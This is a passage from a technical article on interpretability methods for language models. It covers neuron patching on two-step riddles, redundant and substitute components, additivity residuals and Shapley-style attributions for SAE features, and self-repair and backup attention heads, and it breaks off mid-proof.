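Yavuz applied the corrected procedure to riddles that take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The intermediate answer, Simba, is called the bridge. He wrote 20 of these riddles, including one about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands (bridge France, answer Paris), and tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on them. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly but solved only 11 or 12 of the 20 riddles. He kept the riddles where a model answered both steps and the full riddle correctly, with a margin of at least 1 between the first token of the answer and the first token of the bridge.

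To patch the model, he ran it on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), saved the activations at the last token, and wrote 12 of them into the same neurons while the model read the riddle. He counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored the bridge above the answer. To choose the 12 neurons for each model and chain, he ranked the neurons by gradient estimate, measured the top 300 one at a time, and then took six by measured effect and six by estimate, as in his experiment on capital cities.

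| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, chain by chain | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped chains with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
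| Median effect of all 12, as a multiple of the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The change also appeared in generated text, though less clearly. With all 12 neurons patched, the models began their replies with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 chains. Some of these replies then gave the right answer. For example, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Liverpool, England" to a question about the country where the Beatles formed. The random control used only one draw of neurons per question.

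The chosen neurons are specific to their own chain, unlike those in the capital-city experiment. On reworded versions of the same riddle, the ranking of subsets by effect hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Patching the same neurons on a different riddle, using values from that riddle's own first step, typically had an effect of only 9 to 18 per cent of the margin.

The patch typically raised the bridge's score by 4.1 points and lowered the answer's by 3.7, so it doesn't work only by inserting "Simba". Overwriting the same neurons with values from an unrelated riddle also removed 85 to 92 per cent of the margin in a typical chain, although the effect varied widely. Much of the flip therefore seems to come from disrupting "Scar", and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

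Flipping a chain rarely takes all 12 neurons. One neuron is enough in 8 of the 28 flipped chains, and the *Lion King* riddle takes four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. The exact sizes are uncertain because running the same intervention in different ways changed the margin by up to 0.5 points in some cases. Each size is also the smallest found among thousands of subsets, so an error that makes one smaller subset appear to flip the chain can make the reported size too small. When Yavuz stopped counting exact ties as flips, three of the minimal subset sizes changed, and the number of Qwen3-1.7B chains with disjoint flipping subsets fell from four to three.

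### Flipping sets that overlap

In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, at least two flipping subsets had no neuron in common, so no neuron can be indispensable to the flip in those chains. Yavuz measured only the margin for these disjoint subsets and didn't generate text with them. The only four-neuron subsets he did generate text with, for the *Lion King* riddle in Qwen3-1.7B, all contained the same two neurons.

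In the other 11 chains, every two flipping subsets share at least one neuron. Subsets can overlap in this way even when no neuron is indispensable to the flip. For example, if three neurons each lower the margin by 60 per cent, any two are enough, and the minimal flipping sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}. Each pair of sets overlaps, but no neuron is in all three.

Intersecting all the minimal sets, as in step 5, shows whether any neuron is indispensable. A quicker test is to patch the whole pool except one neuron. If the answer still flips, the omitted neuron is not indispensable. If it doesn't flip, the neuron is indispensable, provided that patching more neurons never undoes a flip (monotonicity). For 12 neurons this takes 12 measurements, all already in the table. The pairwise overlap that Yavuz reports doesn't show whether any neuron is indispensable for those 11 chains.

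### When disjoint sets point to substitution

Disjoint flipping sets can arise from surplus, where effects add up, or from substitution, where they overlap. The size of the full group's effect can help distinguish the two.

Write m₀ for the margin before the intervention and Δ(S) for the amount by which patching the set S lowers it. S flips the answer if Δ(S) > m₀. If S and T are disjoint, both flip the answer, and effects add exactly, then

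Δ(S and T together) = Δ(S) + Δ(T) > 2m₀

If no other neuron in the pool shifts the output back towards the original answer, the whole group's effect must also be more than twice the margin. If disjoint flipping sets exist but the group's effect is smaller than that, the effects can't be purely additive, and the neurons must partly substitute for one another in producing the flip.

The median effects in the table are all below 2, which proves the point for some chains but not for every chain. In Llama-3.2-1B, at least six of the 11 chains have effects of 1.89 or less, and seven have disjoint flipping sets, so at least two chains must have both. The same count gives at least two for Gemma-3-1B. It guarantees none for Qwen3-1.7B, because the three chains with disjoint sets could all be among those with the largest effects.

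A neuron that has the opposite effect on the margin could still explain these cases without substitution. That is unlikely to be common, because Yavuz selected neurons for lowering the margin, but he chose half of them by gradient estimate, which can get the direction wrong. Looking up the effect of S and T together, instead of the effect of the whole group, removes this doubt. If their joint effect is below 2m₀, the two sets' effects overlap whatever the other neurons do.

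The joint effects mentioned earlier, at about 0.8 times the sum of the separate effects, also suggest overlap. Yet very few pairs of neurons clearly interacted: 4 of 726 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B. Both findings can hold because many small overlaps, or a ceiling on how far a patch can move the margin, would not show up in a search for interacting pairs. Suppose the separate effects of 12 neurons sum to 10 points and their joint effect is 8. If pairwise interactions account for the missing 2 points, they average 0.03 points over the 66 pairs, which is less than the numerical error of at least 0.125.

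A total effect above twice the margin doesn't guarantee that disjoint flipping sets exist. If one neuron lowers the margin by 1.8 times its original size and the other 11 together lower it by 0.7 times, the total is 2.5 times the margin, but every flipping set has to include the strong neuron.

### Confident answers look more unique

Yavuz found disjoint flipping sets in 13 of the 15 flipped chains whose margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 whose margin was 4 or more. The 12 neurons failed to flip four other chains, all with margins of at least 4.6.

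The additivity argument suggests that apparent uniqueness may reflect how far the answer was from flipping, rather than how the model stores it. Suppose a group of neurons lowers the margin by 9 points in each of two chains. If the margin is 3 in the first chain, the effect is three times the margin, so the group can contain two separate sets that each flip the answer. If the margin is 6 in the second, the effect is 1.5 times the margin, and the group cannot contain two such sets if effects are additive. The neurons would then look redundant in the first chain and closer to unique in the second, even if they worked the same way in both.

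This part of the study is exploratory. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and chains with large margins also differ from the others in their subject and in which model answered. To remove the difference in subject, the comparison can be restricted to the seven chains that all three models qualified for. Of these, disjoint sets exist in one chain for Qwen3-1.7B, four for Llama-3.2-1B and five for Gemma-3-1B. Qwen3-1.7B also had the largest margins, so this result fits the same explanation, but other differences between the models could also account for it. Yavuz recommends reporting the original margin alongside any claim that a set of neurons is necessary or unique.

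### The flip and the original answer

All of these verdicts concern the flip. They don't identify the neurons that the model needs to answer "Scar" in the first place.

A neuron can be indispensable to keeping the model's answer without being indispensable to flipping it. In the eight chains where one neuron is enough to flip the answer, that neuron is indispensable to keeping the answer under this intervention, provided that monotonicity holds. But it isn't indispensable to the flip if the remaining neurons can also flip the answer without it.

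A neuron can count as "indispensable to keeping the answer" even if it doesn't contribute to that answer, because a patch also inserts information. A neuron that is inactive during the riddle contributes nothing to "Scar", but might still produce "Simba" when set to its value from the first step. Removing neurons avoids this problem, but doesn't necessarily make the model output the bridge. When Yavuz zeroed a separately chosen group of 12 neurons, Qwen3-1.7B gave France as the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, which is neither the answer (Italy) nor the bridge (Leonardo).

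A researcher can find out which members of a small group a behaviour needs by removing them in every combination and checking whether the behaviour remains. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this with six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They zeroed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that matter on a wide range of prompts, and measured the behaviour with each of the 64 subsets of the six intact.

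Each subset's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's predictions and the altered model's, which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives averages over 100 prompts and names each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| all except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
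| 14 | 0.68 |
| all except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

No neuron is indispensable on average, since any five preserve the prediction almost perfectly. The neuron in layer 14 preserves most of the prediction on its own, yet removing it from the full group barely changes the prediction. A neuron's effect on its own is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it from the group.

The group also contains disjoint preserving sets if we accept a divergence of up to 0.5. The pair of neurons from layers 5 and 12 meets that standard, and so do four of the five pairs that include the layer-14 neuron. At least two of those four include neither the layer-5 nor the layer-12 neuron, so they share no neuron with the first pair.

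Shilov and colleagues describe the neurons as casting redundant votes of unequal weight. The divergence doesn't distinguish between votes that simply add up to more than the model needs and neurons that substitute for one another. Like a probability near 1, it barely changes while the model strongly favours its prediction, even if the margin is shrinking. The experiment also used only prompts on which the six neurons had already passed tests of necessity and sufficiency as a group, so it shows how they contribute on those prompts, not how often the model relies on them.

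Other groups have an indispensable member. In a group of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both groups pass the same test when a researcher removes each one as a whole.

### The threshold and the number of prompts

A complete table covers every subset, but whether a subset passes still depends on the threshold the researcher sets and the number of prompts used to test it. He and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed. The models read sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and had to supply the name that occurs once. The researchers patched sets of attention heads by replacing their outputs at the last token with their outputs from a sentence that repeated the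 other name. A set passed if the patch made the model prefer the other name on more than 90 per cent of the prompt pairs. The sets that pass are flipping sets, as in Yavuz's study.

The smallest passing set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. In each case, no other set of that size within the pool of 14 passes, so it is the only cardinally minimal set. Its heads aren't necessarily indispensable to the flip, because larger subset-minimal sets could still avoid some of them.

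With the threshold at 95 per cent, GPT-2 small needs four heads from the pool and the other models need two or three. In one model, the smallest set that passed went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training. The best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent, and the model's accuracy on the task never fell below 98.5 per cent.

Testing many subsets on a limited number of prompts also favours subsets that score well by chance. To measure this effect, He and colleagues placed the threshold half a percentage point above the best subset's true success rate, so every subset's true rate was too low to pass. At least one subset still appeared to pass 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts, and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. A researcher can guard against this by retesting the winning subset on new prompts.

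Showing that a small set of heads is enough is much easier than showing that no smaller set would do, because finding one working set proves the first claim, while the second requires every smaller set to fail. In seven newer models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to confirm that some set of a given size was enough. Ruling out every head individually at the 90 per cent threshold took 672 to 2,560 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000.

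## Estimating interactions in groups too large to enumerate

A group of 16 features has 65,536 subsets, and a group of 30 has more than a billion. For groups this large, researchers measure the model's response to a random sample of subsets, fit a simple formula to the results, and use it to predict the response to the subsets they haven't tried.

### Fitting a formula to sampled subsets

The simplest formula gives each feature a fixed effect. If S is the set of features that stay in place, the additive formula is

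a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ

where the sum runs over the features in S. The pairwise formula adds a term for every two features in S:

a(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ

A positive θᵢⱼ means that the two features have a larger combined effect than expected from their separate effects. A negative one means that their contributions overlap, as when one can replace the other.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw random subsets, for instance by tossing a fair coin for each feature to decide whether it stays.
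2. Run the model with each subset in place and record the margin.
3. Set about a third of the results aside.
4. Fit the additive formula to the remaining results by least squares, then fit the pairwise formula.
5. Use both formulas to predict the results set aside, and compare their errors.

Step 5 is needed because the extra terms in the pairwise formula will improve its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if those terms are worthless. The formula has 137 coefficients for 16 features and 5,051 for 100, so the sample has to grow quickly with the number of features.

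### Measuring what the formula misses

Ma, Mei and Sala propose a score for the error that remains, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. Take the best possible formula with terms for groups of up to r features. Its residual is

SARᵣ = (average squared error of the formula) / (variance of the response)

where the average and the variance both run over all subsets. If SAR₁ is 0.05, single effects explain 95 per cent of the variation in the response. The difference between SAR₁ and SAR₂ is the share that pairs add. A researcher who has only a sample estimates these values from the unseen subsets, and the estimate also includes the error in fitting the coefficients.

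The residual consists entirely of interactions. Write g for the model's response. The interaction between features i and j, when the features in T are also in place, is

g(T, i, j) − g(T, i) − g(T, j) + g(T)

Larger groups have a similar alternating sum. Ma, Mei and Sala prove that if each feature stays independently with probability p, a group of k features contributes

[p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (its average interaction)² / variance

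and SARᵣ is the sum of these contributions over all groups with more than r members. With a fair coin, the weight in front is 1/16 for a pair, 1/64 for a group of three and 1/256 for a group of four.

The residual also limits how badly the formula can rank subsets. The ordering error is the share of the total squared difference in response, over random pairs of subsets, that comes from pairs the formula ranks in the wrong order. For the best formula of order r, this error is at most SARᵣ, because the formula can reverse two subsets only if its errors on them differ by at least as much as their true responses do.

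### A small residual can hide decisive redundancy

The five-feature example shows what these numbers can leave out. Let the response be 1 when A and at least one of B, C and D are in place, and 0 otherwise. E has no effect, so it can be ignored. The response is 1 in 7 of the 16 subsets of A to D, so its variance is 7/16 × 9/16 = 63/256.

With a fair coin, a feature's additive effect is the average difference it makes across all subsets of the others. A makes a difference unless B, C and D are all missing, so its effect is 7/8. B makes a difference only when A is present and C and D are missing, so its effect is 1/8. C and D also have effects of 1/8 each. An effect θ contributes θ²/4 to the variance. Together the four effects explain 52/256 of the total variance of 63/256, leaving 11/256, so SAR₁ is 11/63.

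Each of the six pairs has an average interaction of 1/4 in size and explains another 1/256. That leaves 5/256, so SAR₂ is 5/63.

| Largest group with its own term | Residual | Predicted drop when B, C and D go |
|---|---|---|
| one feature | 11/63 (0.17) | 3/8 |
| two features | 5/63 (0.08) | 3/4 |
| three features | 1/63 (0.02) | 7/8 |
| four features | 0 | 1 |

The true drop is 1, because the behaviour ends. The additive formula explains 83 per cent of the variance but predicts that most of the response will remain. It also gives every preserving set a score of at least 13/16 and every other set at most 11/16, so its ordering error is zero. Removing a group of features can therefore end the behaviour even when the formula has a low residual and ranks the sets perfectly.

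The pairwise terms reduce the residual from 0.17 to 0.08, and their signs also show the structure of the example. A interacts positively with each of B, C and D because it needs one of them. B, C and D interact negatively with one another because they are substitutes.

The problem gets worse as the number of substitutes grows. With ten interchangeable features instead of three, SAR₁ falls to about 0.002, and the additive formula predicts a drop of only 1 per cent when all ten are removed. The informative subsets, which keep A and remove all ten, make up on average one in 2,048 fair-coin subsets, so a sample of 384 has an 83 per cent chance of containing none. Keeping each feature with a probability of 1/11 instead would produce about 13 of them in 384. A researcher who already suspects a group can remove the whole group without sampling.

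### Sixteen SAE features in three language models

Ma, Mei and Sala measured the residual in 18 settings, combining three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) with six behaviours, such as copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. For each prompt, they sampled 384 subsets of the 16 most active SAE features, including each feature with probability 1/2. They used 256 subsets for fitting and 128 for testing.

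Single effects explained most of the variation. With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median residual (SAR₁) ranged from 0.015, for Mistral-7B identifying the indirect object of a sentence, to 0.082, for Llama-3.1 8B choosing a pronoun. Later layers had lower residuals than early ones in eight of nine comparisons, partly because less computation remains in which the features can interact. For name copying in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24.

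The residual might be low for any set of directions, so the researchers compared SAE features with rotated versions of them. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum. Keeping all 16 or removing all 16 therefore gives the same activation as before, and the results differ only when some are kept and others removed. The rotation also leaves the average squared size of the edits unchanged, so the comparison isn't between large and small edits.

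The SAE features had a lower median residual than random mixtures in all 18 settings, with 100 prompts in each. The gap was wide for verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 against 0.120) and almost absent for comparing numbers in the same model (0.0646 against 0.0656). SAE features are thus usually better units for an additive description than random mixtures. The comparison doesn't rule out that another trained dictionary would do better.

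Adding pairwise terms improved the predictions in every setting. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses on unseen subsets rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. When the researchers used each formula to choose the best of the unseen subsets, the average shortfall fell from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent of the range of responses. The extra coefficients alone don't explain the gain, because a formula with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms in place of the 120 pairs did worse in all 18 settings.

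The pairwise formula improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings when fitted to 160 subsets, but in all 18 when fitted to 224. Drawing new samples of subsets barely changed the rank correlations, but estimates of SAR₁ for a single prompt typically varied by 14 per cent, so the rankings are more dependable than the exact residuals.

However, these tests provide little evidence about minimal sets. A search for small preserving or breaking sets depends on nearly empty and nearly full subsets, but about 98 per cent of fair-coin subsets of 16 features keep between 4 and 12. Only about eight of 384 draws fall outside that range. The researchers repeated the ranking test in nine settings, keeping each feature with a probability of 0.75, and pairs helped in all nine. But this moves the sample towards fuller subsets, which are even less likely to omit all the features in a group of substitutes.

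### Adding features instead of removing them

Interactions were much larger when Ma, Mei and Sala steered Llama-3.1 8B with several features at once. Their 16 features, each from a different layer, came from CorrSteer, an earlier method that selects features by correlation. They measured the model's accuracy with 1,024 combinations of these features on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

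The additive formula left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the features' individual effects are a poor guide to their combined effect. The pairwise formula, which also includes every pair, raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779 but still left 39 per cent of the variance unexplained.

The gain also varied between subjects. In chemistry the correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.713, but in law it fell from 0.506 to 0.416, and it fell slightly in three other subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, so chance changes in a few answers could noticeably shift the correlation.

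The steering residuals aren't directly comparable with those from the removal tests, which mostly used margins at one layer. The steering test used accuracy and made changes at 16 layers. Because accuracy counts each answer only as right or wrong, it can create interactions even if the features' effects on the underlying scores add up exactly.

### Shapley values and dividends

A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also gives each feature a single number, but it averages differently. If we restore the features one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the response when we restore it, averaged over all possible orders.

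In the example, restoring A brings the behaviour back unless A comes first, so its value is 3/4. If A comes first, the next feature restored brings the behaviour back, so B, C and D each have a value of 1/12. The four values add up to 1, the full response, whereas the additive effects, 7/8 for A and 1/8 for each of the others, add up to 5/4. Both methods underestimate the importance of the substitutes B, C and D as a group. Their Shapley values sum to only 1/4, though removing all three ends the behaviour.

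Shapley values also can't distinguish indispensable features from redundant ones in general. With four features, each has a Shapley value of 1/4 whether the behaviour needs all four or any one is enough. The additive effects are also identical, at 1/8 each. Only the interactions differ, as pairs of features interact positively in the first case and negatively in the second.

Harsanyi dividends keep this information by assigning a number to each group. The response to a group is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets (Bouchaffra, 2026, *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*). The calculation starts with the smallest groups, and each larger group's dividend is its response minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it.

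In the example, no feature produces a response alone, so the dividends of single features are zero. A and B together produce a response of 1, so their dividend is +1, and the same holds for A with C and A with D. A, B and C together also produce 1, but the dividends of A with B and A with C already add up to 2, so the dividend of the triple is −1. By the same reasoning, the other two triples that include A have a dividend of −1, and the group of all four features has a dividend of +1. All other groups have a dividend of zero.

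Splitting each group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley values. A's value is half the dividends of its three pairs, plus a third of the dividends of its three triples, plus a quarter of the whole group's dividend, which comes to 3/2 − 1 + 1/4 = 3/4.

B and C are substitutes, but their dividend is zero because it measures their interaction when all other features are missing, and B and C have no effect without A. Their substitution appears only in the dividend of A, B and C. The average pairwise interaction underlying SAR does reflect it, because half of the sampled subsets include A.

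Dividends also depend on the quality of the measurements used to calculate them. Bouchaffra calculated them from the entropy (the variability) of attention heads' outputs on 500 examples, not from the heads' effects on behaviour. Nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, scored about 6.215. That is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest score possible with 500 examples, so it reflects the sample size much more than the heads.

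### When the pool is too large for every pair

With hundreds of features, there are too many pairs, let alone larger groups, to fit one by one, so some methods assume that only a few interactions matter. Much of the evidence concerns words in a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions closely reproduced a model's output for every way of masking the words it tested. The method in *SPEX* (2025) learns such interactions from a sample of masks, and it recovered more human-labelled interactions than two methods restricted to groups of up to three.

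A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), applies the idea to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reduced model answered history questions more accurately with the heads ProxySPEX selected than with those selected by LASSO, a regression that sets weak effects to zero. Interactions between heads accounted for a larger share of the response in deeper layers. The trend for SAE features was the opposite, but that study removed features rather than heads.

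The assumption that few interactions are non-zero suits features that are needed together better than features that can replace each other. If A stays in place, the substitutes B, C and D have seven non-zero dividends, and ten substitutes would have 1,023, including one for the whole group of ten. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) explicitly assumes that interactions among more than a certain number of features are negligible. But it also uses OR terms, which are active when any member of a group is present, and a single OR term describes ten substitutes exactly.

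### Taking the minimum instead of the average

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant given all the other features. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example from statistics in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome, but their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃.

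MinShap therefore takes the smallest contribution that a feature makes to any set of the others. This minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full set of others, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti call this condition null monotonicity, prove it for a common class of statistical models, and argue that it should hold approximately for SAE features.

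The five-feature example violates it. B adds nothing on its own but restores the behaviour once A is present. A also adds nothing on its own, so its minimum contribution is zero and MinShap would classify it as redundant, even though removing A ends the behaviour.

Zheng and Raskutti list strong redundancy as one possible cause of such violations in circuits. Here, the violation comes from the joint need for A and B. If A stays in place, B, C and D satisfy the condition, and MinShap correctly shows that none of them is individually necessary in the full set. But it also gives E a score of zero, so MinShap adds nothing to what removing one feature at a time already shows.

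### Redundancy ratios in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov's ratios of joint to summed effects for Geneformer, 0.74 for pairs of SAE features and 0.59 for triples, came from eight triplets. Each triplet had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven triplets came from a single biological pathway, and one combined DNA damage with cell division. He ablated every combination of features within each triplet in 200 cells and recorded the changes in SAE features at layer 17. He describes the lower ratio for triples as redundancy deepening as more features are involved.

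The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 doesn't require any new interaction among three features. If three features have equal effects and each pair has a ratio of 0.74, the pairwise overlaps alone would lower the ratio for all three to 0.48, which is below the measured 0.59.

The features are in different layers, so the ratio may instead fall below 1 because they form a chain, even if neither can replace the other. If a feature in layer 0 drives one in layer 5, ablating the first also silences the second, so ablating both has little more effect than ablating the first alone. An earlier study of the same model, Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), contains evidence of such chains. He ablated 120 features one at a time, and about 80 per cent of the significant effects were reductions in later features' activity. He concluded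 that features mostly carry necessary rather than redundant information.

The unit of measurement could also produce low ratios. Kendiukhov expressed each effect as Cohen's d, an average change divided by a measure of spread, but didn't specify whether this was the spread of the activations or of the changes. If it was the spread of the changes, two equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell would have a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, without interacting, and three would have a ratio of 1/√3, or 0.58. Both are close to the reported values. The triplet that crossed pathways had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others, which is hard to explain if the overlap comes from features of one pathway carrying the same information. With only one such triplet and no random ones for comparison, the ratios are weak evidence of redundancy.

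### Grouping neurons by their interactions

Pairwise interactions can also help divide a whole layer into groups. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) treats neurons as players in a game where each prefers the partners it interacts with most strongly. An algorithm then forms groups that are approximately stable, meaning that few other groupings would give every member better partners.

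They applied this method to three language models fine-tuned to rank search results. They removed a group by returning its neurons to the weights they had before fine-tuning. Removing a group based on estimated ablation effects lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for a group from ordinary clustering.

The groups clearly affect the models' behaviour, but the paper's labels for the interactions can mislead. Its score measures interactions in the damage from removing neurons, so it labels neurons that back each other up as synergistic and neurons that the behaviour needs jointly as redundant. A stable group with high scores may therefore consist of neurons that back each other up.

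## Finding backups that act only after other parts are removed

A random subset exposes a dormant backup only if it omits every component that the backup stands in for. A researcher who already knows part of a mechanism can search more directly by removing that part and measuring which components the model then depends on.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task that He and colleagues used, where the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues described the circuit that produces this answer. Three of its attention heads, which they called name-movers, attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and raise its score. Removing these heads did little damage, because other heads then raised the score of "Mary" more than before. Wang and colleagues listed eight of these other heads and called them backup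 name-movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage compensation hides. In the intact model, the margin of "Mary" over "John" averages 2.57, and the three name-movers add 2.52 points to it through their own outputs. Yet removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

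McGrath and colleagues tested this by replacing one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

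They also found a different kind of compensation. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, but lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablation was early in the network. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the score.

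A true backup is easy to confuse with a component that erases an earlier component's output, because in both cases removing the earlier component can leave the result unchanged. In a toy model, an earlier component outputs x, which normally equals some value u, a later component outputs f, and the result is x + f. If the later component erases the earlier one, f is always −x and the result is always zero. If it is a true backup, f is zero when x is present and u when x is set to zero, so the result is always u.

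Dropout cannot be the only cause of backups. This training technique switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, but McGrath and colleagues found them in a model trained without it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Researchers call all such compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it outside narrow tasks by ablating individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 points and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

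For each attention head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 per cent of words where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words. For some words it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved when the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

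Rushing and Nanda identified two sources of this compensation. One is normalisation, in which the model divides its final activation vector by a measure of the vector's size before computing the scores. Ablating a head often shrinks the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. Suppose the correct word's score is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and ablating the head increases the remaining contributions by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 points become 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

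The other source is a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 point and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the total by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most made up for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the words tested.

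They also found that the backup name-movers move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. When they gave these heads the activations that the name-movers normally read, the backups began moving names on the original task too. "Backup" therefore describes only what these heads do on that task.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the activation entering each layer may be a rough estimate, which the layer adjusts to reduce the remaining error. If an early head fails to move the name, a later head would then move it because that error is still present. They call this idea speculative and acknowledge evidence against it, including heads that seem to have no backup.

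### Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues use self-repair to search for backups. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), has six steps.

1. Choose a primary set of components that are already known to matter.
2. Run the intact model and record its output.
3. Remove each candidate alone and measure how far the output moves.
4. Put everything back, remove the whole primary set, and record the output as a new baseline.
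5. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn and measure how far the output moves from the new baseline.
6. Subtract each candidate's result in step 3 from its result in step 5, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The difference is the growth in the candidate's effect:

growth = (size of effect with the primary set missing) − (size of effect with it present)

CoAx measures the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all next-word logits, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model. The measure doesn't require specifying an answer, and it ignores any change that adds the same amount to every logit, because such a change doesn't affect the probabilities.

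The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared baselines. With 48 prompts on one graphics processor, scoring every attention head takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

The earlier example of surplus, substitution and dormant backups shows what growth can detect. B, C and D all support the answer "Rome", and the model still gives that answer unless all three are missing. The table shows how many points the margin loses when a researcher removes C.

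| Already missing | Surplus | Substitution | Dormant backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and D | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Under surplus, C's effect never grows, because the features don't interact. If C is a dormant backup, its effect grows as soon as B is missing. Under substitution, C has no effect until both B and D are missing, so its effect would stay hidden if the primary set contained only B. Growth in C's effect therefore shows that C can compensate for the loss of the primary set, but not whether C changes its own output to do so.

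### Why measurements in the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are indistinguishable from irrelevant components in the intact model. Their proof uses a small network whose output is

q + (1 − q) × b

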